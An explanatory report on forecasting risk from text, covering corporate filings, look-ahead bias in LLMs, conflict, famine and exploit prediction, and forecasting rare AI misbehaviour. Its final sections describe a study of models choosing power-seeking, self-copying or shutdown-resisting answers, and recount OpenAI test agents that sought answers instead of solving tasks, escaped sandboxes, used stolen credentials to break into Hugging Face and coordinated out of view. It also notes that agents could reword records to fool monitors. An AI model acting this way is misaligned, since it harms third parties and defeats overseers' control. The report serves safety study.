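"Going concern" usually appears when an auditor doubts that a company can stay in business. If the two reports are otherwise the same, the logarithms of the forecasts differ by 0.172. Since e^0.172 ≈ 1.19, the forecast volatility is about 19% higher for A's shares than for B's. If the forecast for B is 2% a day, the forecast for A is about 2.4%.

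### What the word counts added

Kogan and colleagues used 26,806 reports from 1996 to 2006 and kept only the section in which managers discuss the company's finances and risks. For each test year from 2001 to 2006, they trained the model on reports from the previous five years. The baseline forecast did not use the text and simply predicted that a share's volatility would be the same as in the year before.

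Forecast error here is the average squared difference between the logarithms of forecast and actual volatility. Forecasts from past volatility alone had an error of 0.1576, and the best model using only text had an error of 0.1667. A model using both had an error of 0.1538, which is 2.4% lower than past volatility alone. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.49 using past volatility alone and 1.48 with text added.

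The gain also varied a lot from year to year. Adding text cut the error by about 15% in 2003 but increased it in 2001 and 2002. Another version, trained on only the two most recent years, did 8% better over the whole period than forecasts based on past volatility, but nobody could have known in 2001 that two years of training data would work best.

Kogan and colleagues think the improvement after 2002 came partly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened US reporting rules after the accounting scandal at Enron. The section they analyzed grew from an average of about 5,900 words in 2001 to 9,800 in 2003. The link between some terms and volatility also changed. Before 2002, a report that mentioned "accounting policies" tended to come from a company with volatile shares. The act required more discussion of such policies, and the phrase then became a sign of low volatility. A model trained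 on old reports would have wrongly treated it as a sign of high volatility.

The group also tried to forecast delisting, which happens when a company's shares stop trading on an exchange because of bankruptcy, a merger or a breach of the exchange's rules. Fewer than 4% of reports preceded a delisting. Of the ten companies the model ranked most at risk each year, between six and nine were delisted. However, the model was partly detecting bankruptcies that had already begun, because some of its strongest clues were words such as "petition" and "debtor-in-possession", which companies use once they are in bankruptcy proceedings.

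### Word lists, FinBERT and language models

In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published lists of words that are negative, uncertain or litigious in financial writing. General-purpose lists misclassify many words in financial text. For example, they may class "liability" as negative, although it is a standard balance-sheet term.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives*, turn two of the lists into a score:

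0.7 × (negative words per 1,000) + 0.3 × (uncertain words per 1,000).

A report of 10,000 words might contain 200 negative words, such as "default" and "impairment", and 100 uncertain ones, such as "contingent". That is 20 negative and 10 uncertain words per 1,000, so its score is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17. Anyone can check the score by counting, but a word list ignores context, so "we avoided a default" adds as much to the score as "we expect a default".

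BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word based on the words around it. Researchers later trained versions of it on financial text, several of which are called FinBERT. A typical version labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral, and can often distinguish "losses narrowed" from "losses widened". An analyst can then use the share of negative sentences in a regression instead of a word count.

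Lenders also have private texts, such as loan applications and loan officers' notes. Early researchers looked for crude clues in them, including spelling mistakes and emotional words, according to *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026). *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) dates the first use of BERT on loan officers' assessments to 2021. It also cites a 2022 study by Kriebel and Stitz, who found that even short texts about borrowers considerably improved default forecasts.

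Larger language models can also identify a risk that the text never names. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *From Transcripts to Insights*, give the example of SK Telecom, a Korean phone company. In 2018, analysts on its earnings call kept asking about the sale of phones bundled with contracts, which governments were then considering regulating. An older measure, which counts political phrases near the word "risk", scored the company's political risk at zero. GPT-3.5 identified regulation as a threat and scored the company's risk near the top of the range.

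Kim and colleagues split each transcript into pieces and asked GPT-3.5 about political, climate and AI-related risks. They used one prompt to request a summary of the transcript's contents and another to request an assessment, in which the model could also use its general knowledge. The risk score was the length of the model's answers divided by the length of the transcript.

Companies with higher political and climate risk scores had more volatile shares in the following quarter, and the assessments were more informative than either the summaries or the older phrase counts. The effect was small. When a company's political risk assessment was one standard deviation higher, its implied volatility (investors' expected volatility, inferred from option prices) was 0.04 standard deviations higher. If the score were unrelated to the other variables in the regression, it would explain 0.04², or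 0.16%, of the variation in implied volatility, which is too little to be of much use to a lender on its own.

### How much text adds to numbers

Text seems to help more with forecasting bankruptcy. Zhang and colleagues used 40,475 annual reports by US public companies for the fiscal years 2010 to 2021. Only 128 of the reports, or 0.32%, came from companies that filed for bankruptcy within the next year. The numerical forecast used five accounting figures: size, debt, liquidity, profit and cash flow. Zhang and colleagues then added either the Loughran–McDonald score or a stress score of their own, based on phrases such as "unable to refinance" and "covenant waiver". (A covenant is a condition that a lender attaches to a loan.)

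The stress score covers five themes, including debt, falling sales and dependence on a few customers. Within each theme, a severe phrase counts for 4 points, a moderate one for 2, a mild one for 1 and a reassuring one for −1.5. If the points add up to *p*, and *p* is not negative, the score for the theme is

100 × (1 − e^(−0.28*p*)).

A report with one severe, one moderate and one reassuring phrase about debt gets 4 + 2 − 1.5 = 4.5 points, so its debt score is about 72. The overall score is the average of the five theme scores. Zhang and colleagues left out phrases stating that a company has already filed for bankruptcy, which avoided the main weakness of the delisting test.

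They held back about a fifth of the reports for testing, and 34 of those preceded a bankruptcy. The AUC in the table is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen report that preceded a bankruptcy as riskier than a randomly chosen report that did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Forecast based on | AUC | Bankruptcies found in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting figures | 0.832 | 15 of 34 |
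| Accounting figures and Loughran–McDonald score | 0.860 | 17 of 34 |
| Accounting figures and stress score | 0.902 | 22 of 34 |

Finding 22 bankruptcies instead of 15 is a substantial improvement, but bankruptcies are so rare that the predictions have limited use. The riskiest tenth contained about 765 reports, so only about 3% of these warnings were correct. A lender that refused credit to all of these companies would have turned away 34 that survived the year for each one that went bankrupt. The ranking is more useful for deciding which companies' accounts to read closely.

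The gain is also uncertain because there were so few bankruptcies. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in AUC runs from 0.035 to 0.111. The accounting forecast may have been easy to beat. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the companies' debt ratios are all 0.250, which suggests that the data set uses one default value wherever the real figure was missing. If so, the forecast used little real information about debt, and phrases about debt would seem valuable as a result. The forecast also left out share prices, which often fall well before a bankruptcy.

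The stress phrases reflect themes in US supervisors' guidance to lenders. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gives most weight in one handbook to the borrower's main source of repayment and asks for rigorous analysis of income, cash flow, debt and liquidity. In guidance issued in 2013, the Federal Reserve and other agencies also emphasised covenants and the ability to pay down debt. A loan analyst can find most of this information in a company's accounts and loan contracts. The guidance shows what supervisors expect lenders to examine, but it is not evidence that lenders rely on text models to do it.

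For credit ratings, *CreditARF* (2025) also reports that several neural networks predicted better when they used annual reports as well as financial data. Results for volatility are less encouraging. *Same Company, Same Signal* (Yu, Liu and He, 2024) uses 1,800 earnings calls, 20 from each of 90 companies. It compares models that used the transcripts with a very simple prediction, the average volatility of the company's shares after its earlier calls. The errors below are averages for 2021 to 2023, on the same kind of scale that Kogan and colleagues used.

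| Forecast based on | Error |
|---|---|
| The same company's volatility after earlier calls | 0.252 |
| Transcripts, best model | 0.260 |
| A random code for each company | 0.265 |
| All companies' volatility after earlier calls | 0.307 |
| GPT-4o's direct forecast, given eight earlier examples | 0.345 |

The simple average beat every model that used transcripts. Yu and colleagues also replaced each transcript with a string of random numbers that was the same for all of a company's calls, and this worked almost as well as the best transcript model. The transcript models had apparently learned to recognise the company and predict its usual volatility. The detector of malicious Android apps described earlier had a similar fault, since it partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

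This comparison tests text against past volatility rather than combining them, so it doesn't prove that transcripts add nothing. But together with Kogan and colleagues' 2.4%, it suggests that text improves a good numerical forecast of volatility by a few per cent at most. Bankruptcy is different, plausibly because a share's past volatility already reflects how investors reacted to years of news about the company, while most companies have no earlier bankruptcy to extrapolate from.

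### Asking a language model for a number

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones can read a whole transcript at once. *MM-FinEval* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, could forecast volatility from 2,045 earnings calls held between 2019 and 2022. Most models received the transcript and up to five presentation slides. Two small Gemma 4 models from Google also received the audio recording.

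For volatility over the next three days, GPT-5.5 had an average error of 0.0221 and Claude 4.8 Opus 0.0139. These errors are large, since the average volatility was only 0.0176. Forecasting this average for every call would have given an error of at most 0.0143, because the average distance from the mean can't exceed the standard deviation. Fifteen of the 19 models had errors larger than 0.0143. The larger Gemma 4 model had the smallest error, 0.0089. Shu and colleagues attribute this result to the combination of text, sound and images, but only the Gemma 4 models received all three, so the difference may be due to the models themselves.

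The benchmark also shows how a badly chosen measure can hide poor performance. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus both score 100% for "directional accuracy" on three-day volatility. This measure checks whether the forecast has the same sign as the outcome, and volatility is never negative, so any positive forecast counts as correct.

It is safer to have the language model score the text and leave the forecast to a statistical model, as Kim and colleagues did. The result then depends on which language model does the scoring. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models from different developers the same 1,946 earnings calls and the same instructions, and compared how they ranked the calls on 13 measures. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models agreed well on how positive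 the calls sounded (0.85). They agreed least on what share of the words were specific details, such as names, dates and sums of money (0.23).

These disagreements don't seem to come from ambiguous calls. When the models disagreed about a company, financial analysts were no more divided than usual, and trading in its shares was normal. The models' confidence ratings did not help identify reliable scores. For some measures, changing the model reversed the apparent relationship between the score and the share price.

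Averaging all seven models made the rankings reliable for ten of the 13 measures, but the actual scores for only five. Such an average is therefore safer for deciding which cases to examine first than for triggering an action at a fixed score. An organisation that switches to another model has to set the threshold again. Boustanifar and Mansouri mostly used inexpensive models available in November 2025. More advanced models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

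### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias occurs when a test of a forecast uses information from after the forecast date. Kogan and colleagues trained their model only on earlier reports, so there was little chance of this bias. When a language model is trained on much of the internet, its training data may include what later happened to the company.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) uses Kodak as an example. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a US government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao and colleagues gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock market symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a researcher had shown it the headline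 about the loan and asked for a forecast, a correct answer would have been very little evidence of good judgement.

Gao and colleagues turned this into a general test. For each company and date, they add the probabilities the model gives to "up" and "down" when it has no other information. A high total means the model has probably memorised something about the outcome. They then check whether its forecasts from text are more accurate where the total is high.

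The forecasts were more accurate when this total was higher. When the model used headlines to forecast the next day's returns, an increase of one standard deviation in the total strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 32%. When it used earnings calls to forecast companies' investment, the link strengthened by 12%. For dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023, the total fell almost to zero and the extra accuracy disappeared.

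Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in particular quarters and told it to use no information from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters within its training data. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time. The 40% is imprecise because there were few such quarters, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

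Removing names often fails as well. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. It also recognised every anonymised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The bias can affect simple labelling too. A model trained on text about the crash of 2008 may label a cheerful 2007 article about the housing market as ominous. The bias is also a concern for Kim and colleagues' risk assessments, which worked best when the model used its general knowledge. They therefore repeated their analysis on calls from January 2022 to March 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data ended. Higher political and climate scores still went with higher volatility, so the small effect they found is probably real. The calls in the *MM-FinEval* test took place years before the release of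 models such as GPT-5.5. Memorized outcomes could therefore have helped these models, yet they still made large errors.

The most reliable solution is to test a model only on events after its training data ends. But according to *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), this period is too short for reliable conclusions, and longer tests are misleading. The problem can be especially severe for bankruptcy prediction. Zhang and colleagues' data contain about 11 bankruptcies per fiscal year, so a lender would have to wait many years to collect enough for a good test, and by then the model would be obsolete.

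*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* proposes a way to use older data. The method uses one prompt to bring out what the model has memorized about the outcome, then subtracts the influence of that memory from the model's answer. This may reduce the bias, but a researcher can't be sure that the prompt brought out everything the model had memorized.

*DatedGPT* (2026) avoids the problem by training twelve models, each on text that ends in a different year between 2013 and 2024. When forecasting returns from headlines, models trained on text from the outcome period gained an extra 0.26 percentage points of return for each standard deviation of their signal. The dated models have only 1.3 billion parameters each, so even a fair test of them is weak evidence of how well a much larger model would forecast.

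Look-ahead bias can make a system look better in historical tests than it is, so people may expect too much of it when they start using it. The bias doesn't affect live forecasts, because nobody has yet written about the outcome. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) notes that trading systems' profits in historical tests often collapse once trading moves beyond the period covered by the model's training data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposes testing forecasting tools for leaders on pivotal historical events, and this test would have the same problem. Giving a current language model only documents from before the event would not be enough, because its training data almost certainly covers the event.

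### When companies write for machines

Companies know that software reads their reports. Automated downloads of US annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A company that wants a favourable score has a reason to choose words that suit the software.

*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found evidence that companies avoid words that machines will count as negative. It used the publication of Loughran and McDonald's word lists in 2011 as a natural experiment, since companies could not know before then which words the lists would count as negative. Afterwards, companies whose reports had many machine readers cut back on the listed words, compared with words that only dictionaries for human readers treat as negative. This comparison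 matters because a company whose business was simply improving would probably use fewer negative words of both kinds.

The journal version of the study reports a similar response after BERT became available in 2018. The change was greater in companies that needed outside funding, which are often the ones whose risk lenders most want to know. Speech-analysis software also rated executives at companies with many machine readers as sounding more positive and excited.

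Suppose the managers of invented company A replace three-quarters of their uses of "loss" and "net loss" with milder terms that the model ignores. The count for "loss" falls from 40 to 10 and the count for "net loss" from 20 to 5. The forecast of volatility falls by about 5.5%, although nothing about the business has changed. The logarithm limits the drop, because the few remaining mentions still have much of the original effect on the forecast. The same change in wording would lower the forecast more if the model weighted words in direct proportion to their counts.

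A model trained on older reports will underestimate the risk of companies that have since changed their language. Retraining on recent reports can correct the average error, but the model will then rate careful writers as too safe and companies that describe their problems plainly as too risky. An AI agent could similarly adapt its wording if its developers trained it against a monitor that reads its written records.

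Cao and colleagues measured the change in companies' wording but did not measure how much worse it made forecasts. Companies adapted their wording more when they faced less risk of lawsuits, so the prospect of having to defend a statement in court seems to restrain them. A forecaster can also guard against this adaptation by giving more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as audited cash flow, and by keeping its list of warning phrases secret.

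## Can text-based forecasts warn of other dangers, including dangerous AI behaviour?

Forecasts from text can warn of wars, food crises and attacks on software, and they help most where official figures arrive late or past events don't help predict new ones. There is far less evidence that anyone can forecast misbehaviour by AI systems.

### Why new wars are harder to predict than old ones

Countries that have just stopped fighting often start again. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, used records of deaths in armed conflict for about 190 countries and counted any month with at least one death as a month of conflict. The chance of an outbreak in the next month is close to 40% right after fighting stops, but only about 0.2% after ten years of peace. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict, so a forecaster can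 score well just by naming countries that were recently in conflict, which governments can easily identify without a computer.

Mueller and Rauh therefore wanted to predict outbreaks in peaceful countries as well, using more than 4 million articles from newspapers and news services. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to measure the share of each country's monthly news devoted to each of 30 topics. One topic includes "terrorist" and "kill", for example, and another includes "export" and "tariff". A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, then estimated the probability of an outbreak in the following month. The forecasts for each month from February 2005 to August 2020 used only information available at the time, to guard against look-ahead bias.

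The table gives each forecast's AUC, the measure used earlier for bankruptcy forecasts. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecast based on | All countries | Countries at peace for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Time since earlier violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all countries, adding news coverage to three measures of how long ago the last violence occurred did not improve the forecasts. In countries that had been at peace for ten years, those measures did little better than guessing, and the news provided all the forecasting power. Newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism before a new outbreak of violence as in peaceful months. They also wrote less about trade and the economy, and this drop was part of the signal.

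An AUC of 0.79 is still too low to make most warnings correct when outbreaks are rare. Suppose a model flags 70% of the months before an outbreak and 25% of the others, which is roughly what such an AUC allows. About 65% of its warnings are correct if the risk of an outbreak is 40%, but only about one in 180 is correct if the risk is 0.2%. The same base-rate problem limits intrusion detectors. When outbreaks are rare, the model also has few examples to learn from.

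Deciding which warnings were correct can be difficult too. The estimated risk for Lesotho rose in 2014 during a political crisis that included gunfire and an apparent coup attempt. The database recorded no outbreak, so this counts as a false alarm, even though a diplomat would have had good reason to prepare for trouble there. The model clearly missed the violence in Belarus in August 2020.

Simple forecasts based on past violence are generally hard to beat. The Oslo peace research institute PRIO asked research teams to predict deaths in armed conflicts from July 2024 to June 2025, and 13 institutions took part. In February 2025, the organisers' benchmark was ahead of every entry, although it is based on little more than the assumption that the coming months will resemble the recent past. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) tested models that used only text against a similar benchmark. Some beat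 it clearly, some barely beat it, and one built on the language model Mistral did worse, despite having many more parameters than the models that succeeded.

### Hunger and disease

News has helped more with food crises, partly because the usual data are slow. In *Predicting food crises using news streams*, Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023) searched 11.2 million articles for phrases that journalists and researchers link to famine, such as "floods" and "pests". For each of the 167 phrases they kept, they calculated the monthly share of articles that mentioned both the phrase and a given district. They aimed to predict each district's phase on a five-point scale of food insecurity, from minimal to famine. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) publishes these phases three or four times a year.

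The comparison model used the traditional indicators, including rainfall, vegetation, food prices and conflict deaths. In the table, an outbreak means a district reached phase 3 ("crisis") or worse for at least two periods in a row. The models forecast three months ahead, with thresholds set so that 80% of their warnings were correct.

| Forecast based on | Outbreaks predicted, of 1,852 | Most severe outbreaks predicted, of 48 |
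|---|---|---|
| Traditional indicators | 1,145 | 26 |
| News | 1,432 | 33 |
| Both | 1,677 | 43 |

FEWS NET's experts predicted about half of the outbreaks, and 71% of their warnings were correct. Adding news to the traditional indicators improved predictions up to 12 months ahead. In Yambio county in South Sudan, reports of crop pests peaked in September 2016, when an invasive caterpillar called the fall armyworm was spreading. Satellite measures of vegetation showed the damage four months later, and the county's food insecurity phase rose from 2 to 3 a month after that.

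These gains are much larger than those text brought in finance, but they may be overstated. The analysts who decide each district's phase can read the same news as the model, so the model may partly be predicting how they will react to it. The forecasts are also less accurate where journalists report less. When Balashankar and colleagues removed the ten largest news sources, the average error rose by 39%, though the remaining news still improved the forecasts. According to Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis*, updated in July 2026, many traditional hunger-monitoring tools have lost capacity and data. This makes news more valuable as a substitute, but it also leaves less official data for training such models and checking their forecasts.

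For disease, the best-known attempt was Google Flu Trends, which from 2008 used people's web searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from official figures that were two weeks old. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information. As with wars, the unfamiliar case was harder to forecast, and the original version badly underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the normal flu season.

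### Which software flaws will attackers use?

Organisations can't repair every flaw in their software immediately, and attackers use only a few of them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes updated scores every day. The model learns from the written description of each flaw, the product it affects, whether anyone has published code for exploiting it, and records of real attacks.

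The obvious baseline is to repair the flaws rated most severe on a standard scale from 0 to 10. FIRST compared the two approaches in 2023 on about 139,000 flaws, of which attackers used 2.7% in the following 30 days.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to repair | Attacked flaws covered | Repairs that were to attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

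With EPSS, an organisation would have done about a twentieth of the work and still repaired most of the flaws that attackers used. This is probably the most practical forecast in this section, because the response is obvious and takes little effort. But the test counts flaws that attackers were already using, so it doesn't show how well EPSS predicts a first attack. EPSS also learns from what past attackers found convenient, such as ready-made exploit code, and an AI agent that writes its own exploits may choose different flaws.

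### How do language models compare with expert forecasters?

Each of these systems took years of specialised work and forecasts only one kind of event. A language model can attempt almost any forecasting question, and in 2026 the best AI forecasting systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases, including one on armed conflict. The scoring starts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is

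*B* = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 20% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.04. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. The benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty, because forecasters answer different questions, and then converts them to a scale called the Brier Index. As Epoch AI explains, 100% on this index is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. The formula 100 × (1 − √*B*) fits all three points, and it would put the forecast of 20% at 80%.

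In October 2025, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.102 and trailed superforecasters by 0.017, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute expected models to catch up around November 2026, but in July 2026 it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

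The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, which weakens this comparison. Good Judgment raises this objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says the comparison grows less reliable over time. Market questions also have public prices, so a system can do fairly well by staying close to them.

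A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first problem, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_professionals),

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03. That is like giving 49% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 60%. By summer 2026 the average was −0.26, equivalent to 59.8% against 60%, which is far too small a difference to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. In a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, an AI took first place for the first time in September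 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Parity is therefore a fair description for questions about public events. But defenders often need to answer conditional questions, such as how much the risk of a break-in would fall if they disconnected a server. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Skill at forecasting from the news also can't make up for missing evidence, and signs that an AI agent is about to misbehave are more likely to be in a company's private logs than in a newspaper.

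### Predicting misbehaviour by AI systems

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests, then release it to people who send billions. A behaviour that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in the test but will occur thousands of times after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, attempts to predict such behaviour before release.

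Jones and colleagues' method relies on models answering partly at random. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, the request still has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request. The developer can also calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word in it, even if the model never gives that answer in the test.

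Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large values, suggests that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*).

In this invented example, the developer tests 1,000 requests. The developer finds the constants *C* and *k* from the ten highest values, then uses the formula for much larger *n*.

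| One request in | Reaches an elicitation probability of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in requests halves the exponent. In the test, even the riskiest request almost never got a harmful answer, but among 100,000 requests the developer should expect one that gets a harmful answer a tenth of the time. Even if each of 100,000 requests had only a 0.001% chance of getting a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

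Jones and colleagues first tried this on misuse, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test results. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

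The tests of misaligned behaviour used system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as health assistant or sales adviser. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under as many as 100,000 of these prompts. Each question had one misaligned answer, such as seeking power, copying the model's own weights elsewhere, or opposing a useful change because it would temporarily shut the model down.

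The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was modest, with errors of 14 points versus 18, when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The method was much better than the simpler one at estimating how rare the troublesome prompts were. It was typically wrong by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

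This is weak evidence that dangerous behaviour by AI agents can be predicted. Choosing an answer in a questionnaire is very different from breaking into a server, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the model might behave differently in more open-ended situations. They also assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, still far fewer than billions. The method can only forecast a behaviour that someone has thought of and can recognise.

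Forecasting a particular incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, is a different task that would require logs or reports from before many earlier incidents, so that a program could learn which signs tend to come first. Mueller and Rauh had 2,112 outbreaks of violence to work with. Serious incidents caused by AI agents are much rarer, companies keep most of the relevant logs private, and a new model may not behave like the last one. A newly released model is like a country with no history of conflict, in that past incidents are little help and any warning has to come from subtler signs.

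One such sign, suggested by Jones and colleagues, is how close the highest elicitation probability comes to a dangerous level. A developer could keep measuring these probabilities after release, using real requests instead of invented ones, and correct the forecast as evidence came in. The proposal is sensible, but their experiments did not test it.

### When a correct warning changes nothing

People may reasonably ignore a warning if acting on it costs too much. Suppose that a disaster would do damage *D*, that prevention costs *I* and works with probability *p*, and that the forecast risk is *q*. Acting pays on average if *q* × *p* × *D* is greater than *I*, or

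*q* > *I* / (*pD*).

Mueller and Rauh use illustrative figures of $100 billion for the damage from a conflict and $1 billion for an attempt to prevent it. If one attempt in four works, acting pays once the risk of conflict exceeds 4%. If only one in 20 works, the risk has to exceed 20%. When they applied these figures to their forecasts, the lowest-cost thresholds were similar, at 4.7% and almost 20%. A country that has been at peace for ten years starts with a risk of about 0.2%, so the news would have to raise that estimate about twentyfold to justify even the more effective prevention. More effective prevention can therefore make a warning useful even if the forecast doesn't improve.

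People also fail to act when the case for acting is strong. From late 2010, FEWS NET and its partners repeatedly warned that failing rains could cause a severe food crisis in Somalia. Donors gave little extra money until the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, when aid increased sharply. A later study estimated that the crisis killed 258,000 people, about half of them children under five. The armed group al-Shabaab had banned many aid agencies from the areas it controlled, and donors feared breaking counter-terrorism laws if the group seized their aid. Some governments also preferred to wait until the crisis was certain.

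Balashankar and colleagues use the same famine to show how news could have helped. In the Somali district of Jamaame, reports of violence began to increase five months before the district's phase jumped from 2 to 4. Their model might have shown earlier which districts were in most danger, but donors already knew that a disaster was likely. Al-Shabaab was also keeping aid agencies out, and more accurate forecasts would not have changed that.

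An AI company could be in a similar position if a forecast suggested that its new model would occasionally attack other companies' systems. Delaying the release would certainly hurt the company right away, while the attacks might never happen and would mostly harm others. Companies can miss even alerts about something already happening, as OpenAI did with alerts about its own agents. If the company did delay and no attacks occurred, nobody could easily tell whether the forecast had been right.

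Some aid agencies deal with this by agreeing in advance on a forecast threshold and a response, so that they pay out as soon as the forecast crosses it. An AI company could likewise decide before testing what level of forecast risk would stop a release, and let someone outside the company check the result.

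## Did AI-based detection work when AI agents broke into real systems?

AI-based detection worked at Hugging Face in July 2026, but the response came too late to prevent much of the damage. A language model helped pick out signs of an intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and staff cut the agents off about two and a half days after they got in. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and reasoning but no AI monitor reading the reasoning at the time, and it took nine days to learn that the agents had broken into another company.

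### The two timelines

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. Instead of solving the tasks, the agents looked for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might store. Some tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

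They held these discussions on an improvised message board, on a server that OpenAI provided for downloading software packages. OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of that investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July.

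The table combines the two companies' accounts. All times in this section are in UTC.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet during training, and an internal team notices some of this around the same time | Agents use exposed account credentials to create files on the site |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue | |
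| 4–5 July | Agents overload the package server, and staff find that they control it and take it offline | |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents are soon back on the internet | |
| 10 July | | Agents find 14 exposed user credentials and check that they work |
| 11 July | | Agents enter the production systems |
| 13 July | | Staff cut the agents off |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
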